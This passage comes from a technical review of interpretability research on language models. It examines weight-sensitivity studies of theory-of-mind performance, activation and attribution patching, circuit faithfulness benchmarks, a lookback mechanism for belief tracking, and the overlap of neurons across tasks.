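The way Wu and colleagues chose how many weights to alter also exaggerates the effect. They tried 25 sizes, from 0.0002% to 0.005% of the weights in each matrix, and reported the one that lowered each model's average score most. The often-quoted 0.001% is therefore only an order-of-magnitude figure, and in ten of the 14 models the largest drop came at a larger size. Even if size made no difference, the lowest of 25 independent, noisy scores would typically fall about two standard errors below their average. That can't explain a loss of 30 points, but it could inflate the smaller losses. Choosing the size on one set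 of stories and testing it on another would have avoided this bias.

### Position and attention

Two further tests show that the altered weights matter outside social reasoning. In the first, the models had to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the 14 models did this much worse after the change, especially for long passages, even though the scoring was lenient and counted how many of the original tokens appeared in the output, in any order. Most models also did worse on the second test, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

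Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how the models represent position. An attention head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector, computed from the current token, and a key vector, computed from the earlier one. Most current models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates each pair of entries in these vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because both vectors rotate, the effect of position on the score depends only on the distance between the tokens. The first pair turns by one radian per token, while the later pairs turn so slowly that their angle hardly changes over a short story.

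In models with RoPE, the queries and keys have especially large values in a few of the slow pairs. The sensitive weights cluster in the parts of the matrices that produce these values. In one of the first layers of Llama-3-8B, for instance, the large values and the sensitive weights are both concentrated around pairs 39 and 40.

Altering the weights also disturbs attention sinks. A head often gives most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which acts as a sink for attention not needed elsewhere. In layer 10, more than 30% of these sinks shifted. In those cases, the average angle between the query and the marker's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, which lowers the marker's score and moves attention to other tokens.

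Wu and colleagues attribute the shift to this angle, but their figures suggest that it accounts for the smaller part of the shift. Multiplying the average vector lengths by the cosines of the average angles gives a fall of about 4 in the marker's score and a rise of about 9 in the scores of other tokens. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages instead of averaging the individual products. They also didn't restore the sinks to see whether the models' answers recovered, so it is plausible but untested that the shift in attention causes the models to fail belief questions.

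No mask size lowered Jamba's scores on the belief stories. This fits the explanation, since Jamba doesn't use RoPE. But Jamba also combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state, so we can't tell from this one model which difference matters. A fairer test would compare two transformers that differ only in their positional encoding.

### Social reasoning or the use of context

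The results better fit the view that these weights help a model find and use information in its context, and that performance on belief stories suffers because answering them requires this ability. Two accounts of the study describe the weights as more specialized. *Sparsity and Scaling*, a set of slides by Wu, gives the aim as isolating parameters "exclusive to ToM reasoning" and calls the result "social circuits". Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* likewise presents the finding as a "small, specialized subset of parameters".

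The selection method would favour weights that matter for answering any question about a passage. For the belief stories, Wu and colleagues measured sensitivity only at the final token, where the model has to take its answer from the story. For web text, they averaged over every token, and many tokens are predictable from the few words before them. Excluding the weights that were sensitive on web text therefore removes those that matter for ordinary prediction, but can leave those used to answer questions about a passage.

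Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. They replaced the largest entries of the queries and keys with an average value while the model read the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, this cut success at finding a passkey hidden in meaningless text from 100% to between 0% and 9%, and accuracy on mathematical word problems from 76.9% to 4.0%. Accuracy on facts about cities, which the model can recall from training, fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. Replacing small entries had almost no effect. GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families without RoPE, did not have the large entries.

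The division between context and memory is imperfect. In the same model, accuracy on facts about art fell by almost 30 points. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 11.0%, well below the 50% or so that guessing between positive and negative would give, so part of the loss may have little to do with understanding the review.

Wu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence for a social interpretation. The MMLU subjects whose scores fell most included business ethics and moral scenarios, while scores in global facts and high-school mathematics fell little or even rose. But ethics questions may not require working out what someone believes, and a small model's mathematics score may already have been too low to fall much.

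Their stories would allow a more direct test. Each story also has a factual question, such as where the keys will be taken from. Researchers could compute the Fisher estimate for both questions, then exclude the weights sensitive to the factual one from those sensitive to the belief one. If altering the remaining weights harmed answers about James's beliefs but not the factual answers or copying, there would be much better reason to call those weights social.

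### Learning which weights to keep

A sensitivity score measures what happens when one weight changes slightly. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead looked for a set of weights that can do a task together. They trained a mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes or keeps each weight. They argue that looking at units can mislead, because a unit may merely pass on signals. Two tasks can use the same units while relying on different weights between those units.

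The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Each weight $w_i$ gets a trainable number $l_i$, and the probability of keeping the weight is $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. At every training step, the procedure draws a mask $b$ from these probabilities, runs the masked network on the task, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

$$L_{\text{task}}(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

where $w \odot b$ multiplies each weight by its zero or one. The second term pushes every probability down, with a strength set by $\alpha$. If the task needs a weight, removing it raises the first term, which pushes its probability back up. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability exceeds 0.5. Allowing only zeros and ones prevents the mask from rescaling weights and so changing the function more freely.

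Csordás and colleagues first trained small networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the middle. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the shared weights would make up only 1/3.8, or 26%, of all the weights used. They therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which would give 100% in that case.

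A second experiment trained networks to add $a$ to $b$ and $c$ to $d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned addition twice, with few shared weights, although it would have been more efficient to learn it once and reuse it. The table shows accuracy after all the weights in one mask were removed, for a feed-forward network and for a recurrent one, which processes its input over several steps.

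| Weights removed | Feed-forward: $a+b$ | Feed-forward: $c+d$ | Recurrent: $a+b$ | Recurrent: $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation within a single ability, addition. It shows that the two sums depend on different weights, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the network had two different abilities. Similarly, if a model used separate weights for stories about moved objects and stories about mislabelled bags, damage could impair either one without the other, even if the model used the same computation for both. A claim about a capacity therefore needs tasks that differ in wording and format but require the same ability.

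The method also found weights in image classifiers that served a single category. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on every category except one, so the procedure could discard weights used only for the missing category. Accuracy then fell sharply on that category but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against a similar blue background.

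A mask is mainly evidence that the weights it keeps are sufficient for the capacity. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, the pressure to remove weights may delete one, even though the intact network used both. Choosing which weights to keep is also a kind of training, and could assemble a working solution that the full network never used. Removing the weights the mask selected and testing the rest, as in the double-addition experiment, guards against this. The networks in these experiments were small, and a search for masks over billions of weights would have far more freedom to assemble such a solution.

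### Clusters in the graph of connections

Both methods start from a task. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, instead looked for modules without giving the network any input. They treated each neuron as a point in a graph and connected neurons in adjacent layers by lines, with the absolute value of the weight as the strength of the line. A good division puts strong connections inside groups and weak ones between them. The normalised cut measures this for groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$:

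$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all the connections of each neuron in the group. Lower values mean better-separated groups.

Suppose neurons A and B in one layer connect to C and D in the next. The connections A–C and B–D have strength 4, while A–D and B–C have strength 1, so each neuron's connection strengths add up to 5. If the groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, the connections between them have a total strength of 2 and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6.

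Any uneven set of weights allows some grouping, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed and depended on the training method. The team also trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. Some networks had to add the two images' class numbers, which required processing each image separately. Others saw only pairs in which both images showed the same class. The networks trained to add were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than those trained on same-class pairs.

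Structural groups still may not match functions. The graph ignores activity, so a strong connection counts fully even if the neuron behind it is almost never active. It also ignores whether a weight is positive or negative. The graph can also change while the network's function stays the same. This happens in networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves such a network's output the same, but it changes the connection strengths and possibly the best grouping.

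Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups do anything distinctive. They disabled each group's neurons one layer at a time and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many of the groups were important, but on average they were not always more important than random ones. This can happen if a few groups matter a lot and many matter less than a random selection. Neurons in the same group also tended to respond to the same image features, so the grouping had some connection with function. They did not tend to respond to the same class labels, which a researcher would probably have checked first.

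A transformer is harder to divide this way because the shared running sum gives each component a possible route to every later one. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) worked from the results of pruning instead of the raw weights. They pruned Llama-type models separately for many multiple-choice datasets, estimated which modules each dataset relied on, and linked modules that supported similar skills. The modules formed communities with distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not group into the researchers' categories, such as memory, language and social cognition.

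Bhandari and colleagues then trained the models further on particular skills, changing only the matching community, a random set of modules of the same size, or all modules. The matching communities' weights changed most, but training them did not give clearly better accuracy than training random modules, and training all modules worked best. This counts against using the communities as targets for training. It is weaker evidence about what they do in the original model, because modules that play no part in a skill may still be able to learn it. Disabling each community and testing every skill would directly test what the communities do. Another approach is to train models to compute in simpler steps that researchers can trace more easily, as OpenAI did in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

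## Evidence from swapped activations and circuits

Ablation removes everything a component was doing, so a capacity can fail for many reasons. Activation patching is narrower because it replaces a component's activation with one from a nearly identical text, so only a difference between the two texts can change the answer. Researchers use these swaps to find important components and assemble circuits. In one study of beliefs, researchers also used swaps to work out the steps a model takes to reach its answer.

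### One swap, step by step

In the story where Mia moves Tom's keys from the bowl to the drawer while he is out, the model has to complete "Tom will look first in the". In the alternative version, Tom watches her, so the right answer changes from "bowl" to "drawer". The two versions should have the same number of tokens, so that every token in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Let $m$ be the score of "bowl" minus the score of "drawer", and suppose $m$ is +4 in the original run and −4 in the alternative one. The researcher runs the original story again but replaces one attention head's output with the output saved from the alternative run. The model computes everything after that head as usual. If $m$ falls to +1, the swap has moved $m$ by 3 of the 8 points that separate the two runs.

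The direction of the swap matters. Moving alternative activity into the original run corrupts a correct answer, which tests whether the component is necessary. Moving original activity into the alternative run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the original answer. The two tests can disagree. Suppose heads A and B both carry the information that Tom was out, and a later head C uses it:

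| Swap | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the original run | "Bowl" is lost | "Bowl" survives |
| Restore A in the alternative run | "Bowl" does not return | "Bowl" returns |
| Corrupt C in the original run | "Bowl" is lost | "Bowl" is lost |
| Restore C in the alternative run | "Bowl" returns | "Bowl" returns |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that a researcher who only restores activity will miss A and B in the first case. A researcher who only corrupts activity will miss them in the second. "Sufficient" also has a weak meaning here, because the test shows only that the component can change the answer while the rest of the model is still processing a story about Tom, Mia and the keys.

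The choice of stories largely determines what the researcher finds. *MIB* points out that in the task with two names, if the alternative prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. In the story about Tom, the keys move in both versions. A component that tracks the keys but not what Tom sees will have much the same activity in both runs, so swapping it has little effect, even if the model can't answer without it. For the same reason, swapping avoids some false alarms. Setting a unit to zero would wreck the model if the unit normally stays near 50 on every input, but swapping it changes almost nothing.

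### Estimating every swap at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. The models in Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, have between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons, so testing each neuron on a thousand pairs would take hundreds of millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair from one run of each text and one calculation of gradients:

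$$\text{estimated fall in } m = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the component's activity, and the gradient is how fast $m$ rises as $a$ rises, computed in the original run. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 in the original run and 0.5 in the alternative run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same from 2.0 to 0.5. Suppose instead that $m$ rises by 3 for each unit of activity until the activity reaches 1, and then levels off. The gradient at 2.0 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but an actual swap would lower $m$ by 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. Attention can level off like this, because a head that already gives 99% of its attention to one token can hardly give it more.

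Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points (0.65, 0.95, 1.25, 1.55 and 1.85), the gradients are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, so the estimate is 1.8, which is much closer to 1.5.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of changing one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component. Single swaps, like single ablations, can therefore mislead even when they are exact. A sensible approach is to use the estimates to shortlist components and then test those components together, as Han and colleagues did by replacing the activity of all their top-ranked neurons at once.

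Their social example also shows that minimal pairs about other minds are hard to write. In one version someone takes credit, which causes anger, and in the other someone helps with a flat tyre, which causes gratitude. The events differ as well as the emotions, so a neuron could score highly by responding to the events alone.

### Three tests for a circuit

Researchers describe how components work together by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can use its output. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can swap only one term. This tests a single edge, such as one head's contribution to another, without changing what the first head contributes elsewhere. A circuit is a small set of these nodes and edges.

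Faithfulness is the extent to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. *MIB* measures it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(N)$ comes from the full model, $m(C)$ from the model with everything outside the circuit swapped to its alternative activity, and $m(\varnothing)$ from the model with everything swapped. In the story about Tom, $m(N)$ is 4 and $m(\varnothing)$ is −4. A circuit with an $m$ of 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

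A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, including backups. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, then check whether the two still behave alike. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components.

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why faithfulness isn't enough to identify the right circuit. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} are both faithful, and both are as small as possible, so preferring small circuits doesn't help to choose between them. Intervening on single nodes shows that both are incomplete. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit {A} still outputs 0 because it doesn't contain B. Only {A, B} matches the network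 under every such intervention.

This is in tension with minimality, since either node in {A, B} looks unnecessary while the other is working. One solution is to require only that each part matters once some of the others are removed. Wang and colleagues did this for their circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2-small. The circuit has 26 attention heads, including some that take over when others fail.

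### How well the methods find circuits

*MIB* compares methods on the two-name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. None of these requires reasoning about beliefs. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of them. One score, circuit–model distance (CMD), is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect 1:

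$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. Lower is better. The table includes two methods from a follow-up competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe.

| Method | Names, GPT-2-small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science, Llama-3.1 8B |
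|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 2025: average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.04 | – |
| 2025: filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

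Attribution patching does far better than chance and can beat exact patching, the method it approximates. *MIB* suggests this is because exact patching is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures edges separately while the benchmark tests them together.

The scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and only a twentieth comes from circuits with less than 5%. A method whose circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior with 2% of the edges but matched it perfectly from 5% upwards would score about 0.03. Hanna and colleagues describe circuits as generally no more than 5% of a model, so the scores depend little on performance at the sizes that matter most.

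The benchmark's other score is the area under the faithfulness curve itself, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. This score is useful for finding components that help with a task, but such circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. The average of four methods reached 2.43 on the two-name task in GPT-2-small.

Three teams entered a total of eight methods in this part of the competition, and many results are missing. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used. Filtering out edges whose effect changed sign between samples generally worked well, but on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B it did worse than integrated gradients, scoring 0.45 against 0.14.

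*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports results for a newer method that accounts for interactions between components. The method's average distance over twelve combinations of model and task was about 0.24. A rival method averaged 0.92, though it scored higher on the other measure, mostly by overshooting. These circuits consist of whole components instead of edges, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

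### A mechanism for tracking beliefs

Researchers can find a faithful circuit without knowing what its parts compute. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains what the parts compute for a simple kind of belief question. In the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Under the rules stated in the prompt, if neither can see the other, Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and the right answer about what she believes the bottle contains is "unknown".

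They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 blocks and answered 95% of these questions correctly. They repeated the experiments in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Most smaller models did poorly, especially when the story included sentences about who could see whom. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without those sentences and 31% with them. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

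The proposed mechanism relies on what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to an earlier token and a later one. The earlier copy, the address, sits beside the information to be retrieved. The later copy is the pointer. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Because the two match, the head attends to the earlier token and moves the information stored there to the later token.

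The references are ordering IDs, which mark whether a character, container or drink came first or second in the story. For the question about Carla's cup, the steps are:

1. Carla and the cup each get the ordering ID "second".
2. The model copies both IDs to the token "coffee", where they serve as an address. The drink's own ID, also "second", sits beside them.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their IDs reach the final token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves the ID "second drink".
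4. A second lookback uses "second drink" as its pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

If this is right, the final token should hold the drink's position before it holds the word. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used an alternative story in which Carla came first and filled the cup with tea. They copied the final token's activity from that run into the original one. The answer should become "tea" if the activity represented the word, or "beer", the first drink in the original story, if it represented "first drink". "Beer" isn't the right answer to either version, but the model gave it consistently when they swapped the activity after blocks 34 to 52. From block 56 onwards, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

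Similar swaps located the earlier steps:

| Activity swapped | Blocks with the predicted effect | What the activity seems to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story, with the drinks' activity held fixed | 20–34 | Their ordering IDs |
| The two drinks | 33–38 | The address and the drink's ID |
| Final token | 34–52 | The position of the answer |
| Final token | From 56 | The answer itself |

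In the second test, the alternative story had the same two sentences in reverse order. "Coffee" received activity from another "coffee" that came first instead of second, so the word itself can't explain why the answer flipped. In the first test, the researchers had to hold the drinks' activity fixed. Otherwise, the swap changed the address and the pointer together, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same, as the hypothesis predicts.

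When the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, a third lookback seems to give Bob access to her information. In blocks 10 to 23, replacing the activity at the sentences about who can see whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing it at the question and answer tokens had this effect only after block 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when the activity was replaced in both places. A lookback would explain this, because changing only the address or only the pointer breaks the match between them.

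Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the third lookback retrieves. In stories with three characters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same mechanism when no character could see another, but none of the three models reliably solved the version in which one could see another. Across these stories, characters either know what a container holds or have no belief about it, so they never hold a false belief. Some experiments on BigToM, a set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs, gave similar results. But the information occupied different subspaces in BigToM, so parts identified with one set of stories may not be the parts that matter in the other.

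### What a mechanism adds to a list

The lookback hypothesis predicts which wrong answer the model will give after a particular swap, in which blocks the swap will have this effect, and when two changes will cancel out, whereas a list of important units predicts only that the model will do worse without them. A list can also hide changes in what the units represent. The same entries of the final token's vector could be listed at blocks 45 and 60, although the vector represents a position at one block and a word at the other. Benchmarks such as *MIB* mostly test whether researchers have found the right parts, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that few benchmarks test whether researchers have explained those parts.

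The mechanism may not be specifically social. Ordering IDs don't have to involve mental states, and *MIB* found good evidence that models answer multiple-choice questions in a similar way, by working out the answer's position and then retrieving it. If belief questions rely on general machinery for tracking who did what to which object, that would explain why disabling the social units in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study often harmed object tracking too. It might also explain why the weights that Wu and colleagues altered mattered for copying as well as for beliefs. This remains a guess, because Prakash and colleagues didn't test whether disabling the mechanism affects other abilities.

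### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, question whether such explanations are unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

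They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This bears directly on the lookback study, which used the same kind of test. Both swapped activity and checked that the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of combinations of circuit and reading rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

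Some of the 85 perfect circuits may be others with useless parts added, since a circuit counts as perfect even if it contains such parts. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so the problem may be less serious in language models, which learn far more than four tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

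Researchers can also find different circuits for the same task in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that circuits with little in common can be faithful to the same task. Li and Subramani found circuits for the same tasks with two attribution methods and measured their overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. The average overlap was 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. One method may be less accurate, though, so the low overlap doesn't prove that both sets of circuits are right.

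One reply is that different circuits may carry out the same computation, a view that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defends. If this is true of the lookback mechanism, different sets of heads could perform the same steps. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested the idea on its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable, so whether the reply works seems to depend on the case.

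The problem may also be smaller when a model's confidence in its answer is high. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative sets of neurons were common at low confidence and less common at high confidence. Prakash and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, which may have reduced the problem. Their swaps also produced several distinctive answers at different depths, and a rival explanation would have to predict all of them. The team didn't test any rival algorithms.

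Several good explanations may be as useful as one to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Having several explanations is a more serious problem for claims about dedicated parts, because the model may also use components outside a faithful circuit for the same task.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues corrupted a model's input, restored the activity of one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact. How much a layer restored the answer barely predicted how well editing it would work, so the layer where patching locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it.

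The two procedures measure different things, so this doesn't show that the tracing was wrong. In the story about Carla, a researcher can change the answer to "beer" by altering the drinks' activity around block 35 or the final token's activity around block 45. Neither location is the single place where the belief is kept. An edit can succeed anywhere along the path, or further on by overriding the result. But the finding undermines using patching alone to choose which weights to edit, and it makes it misleading to say that a fact is stored in the layer with the largest effect.

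Researchers still use this approach, now often with circuits instead of single layers. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) calls it "locate-then-update" and warns against relying on a circuit located once in a model that is still being trained, because training changes the weights and a different circuit may matter later. Bhandari and colleagues' result is consistent with this warning, since training the modules they had matched to a skill worked no better than training random ones.

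## Comparing the parts that many tasks use

Suppose a researcher finds neurons that a model needs to predict where Tom will look for his keys. The neurons may help the model reason about beliefs, but they may also help it track objects, link names to actions, or choose between two containers when it answers. This task alone can't distinguish these possibilities because it requires all of these abilities. If the neurons support reasoning about beliefs, a second belief task with no objects or containers should use many of them, and a task about containers with no people should use few.

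Researchers find the parts that are important for each of many tasks and compare the tasks pair by pair. They either count the parts that two tasks share or test how much one task depends on the parts they found using the other.

### What overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of items in both by the number in at least one. It is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical. If two tasks have lists of 100 neurons each and 20 neurons are on both, the index is 20/180, or about 11%, even though a fifth of each list is shared.

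Now suppose each list is a random draw of a proportion $p$ of the network's $N$ neurons. On average, the lists share $p^2N$ neurons and together contain $(2p - p^2)N$, so the expected overlap is roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p} \approx \frac{p}{2}$$

If each list contains 0.1% of the neurons, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05%. Mistral-Small-24B has about 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, so each list would contain 1,311, and two random lists would share one or two.

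This baseline is too low if important neurons are concentrated in the same layers. If both lists fall within the same quarter of the layers, each contains 0.4% of the neurons there, and chance overlap rises to 0.2%. In practice, concentration can't raise it much further. Two random lists would overlap by 3% only if both came from the same sixtieth or so of the network, which is roughly a single layer.

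Differences in general importance could have a larger effect. Ji and colleagues found neurons that a model needs for almost everything, and such neurons could appear on every task's list. A better baseline would therefore use random neurons that match the listed ones in layer and in importance for predicting ordinary text. Researchers can also estimate how high the overlap could go by making two lists for one task, each from half of the examples. If those lists overlap by only 40%, an overlap of 30% between two tasks is high.

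### Circuits for language and reasoning

In a 2025 preprint, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks are linguistic. For example, the model has to make a verb agree with its subject, or complete "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" with "trults". The other five require reasoning or knowledge, such as remembering which box contains an apple or naming a country's capital. None tests social reasoning, because models generally do poorly at it and a circuit makes sense only for a task the model can do.

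Each task's circuit consists of the fewest top-ranked edges, by estimated effect, that reproduce at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuits range from 0.71% of the edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for questions about the colours of objects. This difference in size limits the overlap index. Even if the agreement circuit lay entirely inside the colour circuit, the index would be only 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24.

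They also measured cross-task faithfulness, the faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task. It is 1 if the circuit does the second task as well as the full model, and 0 if keeping the circuit intact makes no difference.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap of edges | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both linguistic | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both reasoning or knowledge | 0.11 | 0.14 |
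| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Measured by overlap, the linguistic tasks didn't form a unified network, because they shared only slightly more edges with one another than with the other tasks. Nearly all the overlaps were well above the level expected for random edges, which would be about 0.006 for the agreement and colour circuits, but they didn't separate language tasks from reasoning tasks. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped most, at 0.43. The overlap among three tasks that require the model to keep track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

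Reasoning tasks might share edges with linguistic ones because the model has to read them in English. To check this, Hanna and colleagues had one model complete sums such as "25 + 3 =" and had the models repeat a random token. These tasks overlapped with the linguistic tasks by 0.09 on average, so reading English probably isn't the explanation. Some of the shared edges belong to what they call a backbone. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, and the edges common to all tasks mostly connected these layers. Excluding the backbone at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

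Language and reasoning did separate when compared by cross-task faithfulness. When the team grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the linguistic tasks formed their own group. The separation was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components, or of single entries in the components' outputs, than when they consisted of edges.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share ten. Their overlap is 10/190, or 0.05, but the first circuit may still perform the second task well if those ten edges carry most of the information that task needs. If the circuits instead share 90 edges, their overlap is 0.82, but the first circuit will fail the second task if it lacks the only route by which information reaches the output.

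Cross-task faithfulness seems the better measure of whether tasks use the same mechanism, because it accounts for how much each part matters. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that it has its own bias, since a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The scores are also low, with a median of 0.11. A circuit for one linguistic task therefore typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another, far less than a common language system would suggest.

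### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues found a much sharper division in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that engage different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They acknowledge that neuroscientists haven't tested many of these tasks in people.

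For each task, the team used attribution patching at the last token before the answer to list the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that most supported the right answer. The Jaccard overlap between lists averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. These are the raw values, which the team rescaled only for a diagram.

Two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of the neurons on their lists. Two tasks in different domains shared about 6%, which is still about 60 times the overlap expected between random lists. Han and colleagues' significance test shuffles the domain labels among the tasks, so it shows that overlap is higher within domains than across them but doesn't provide a chance level for either.

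The sharpness of the division depends on the length of the lists:

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap of random lists | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio of within to across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

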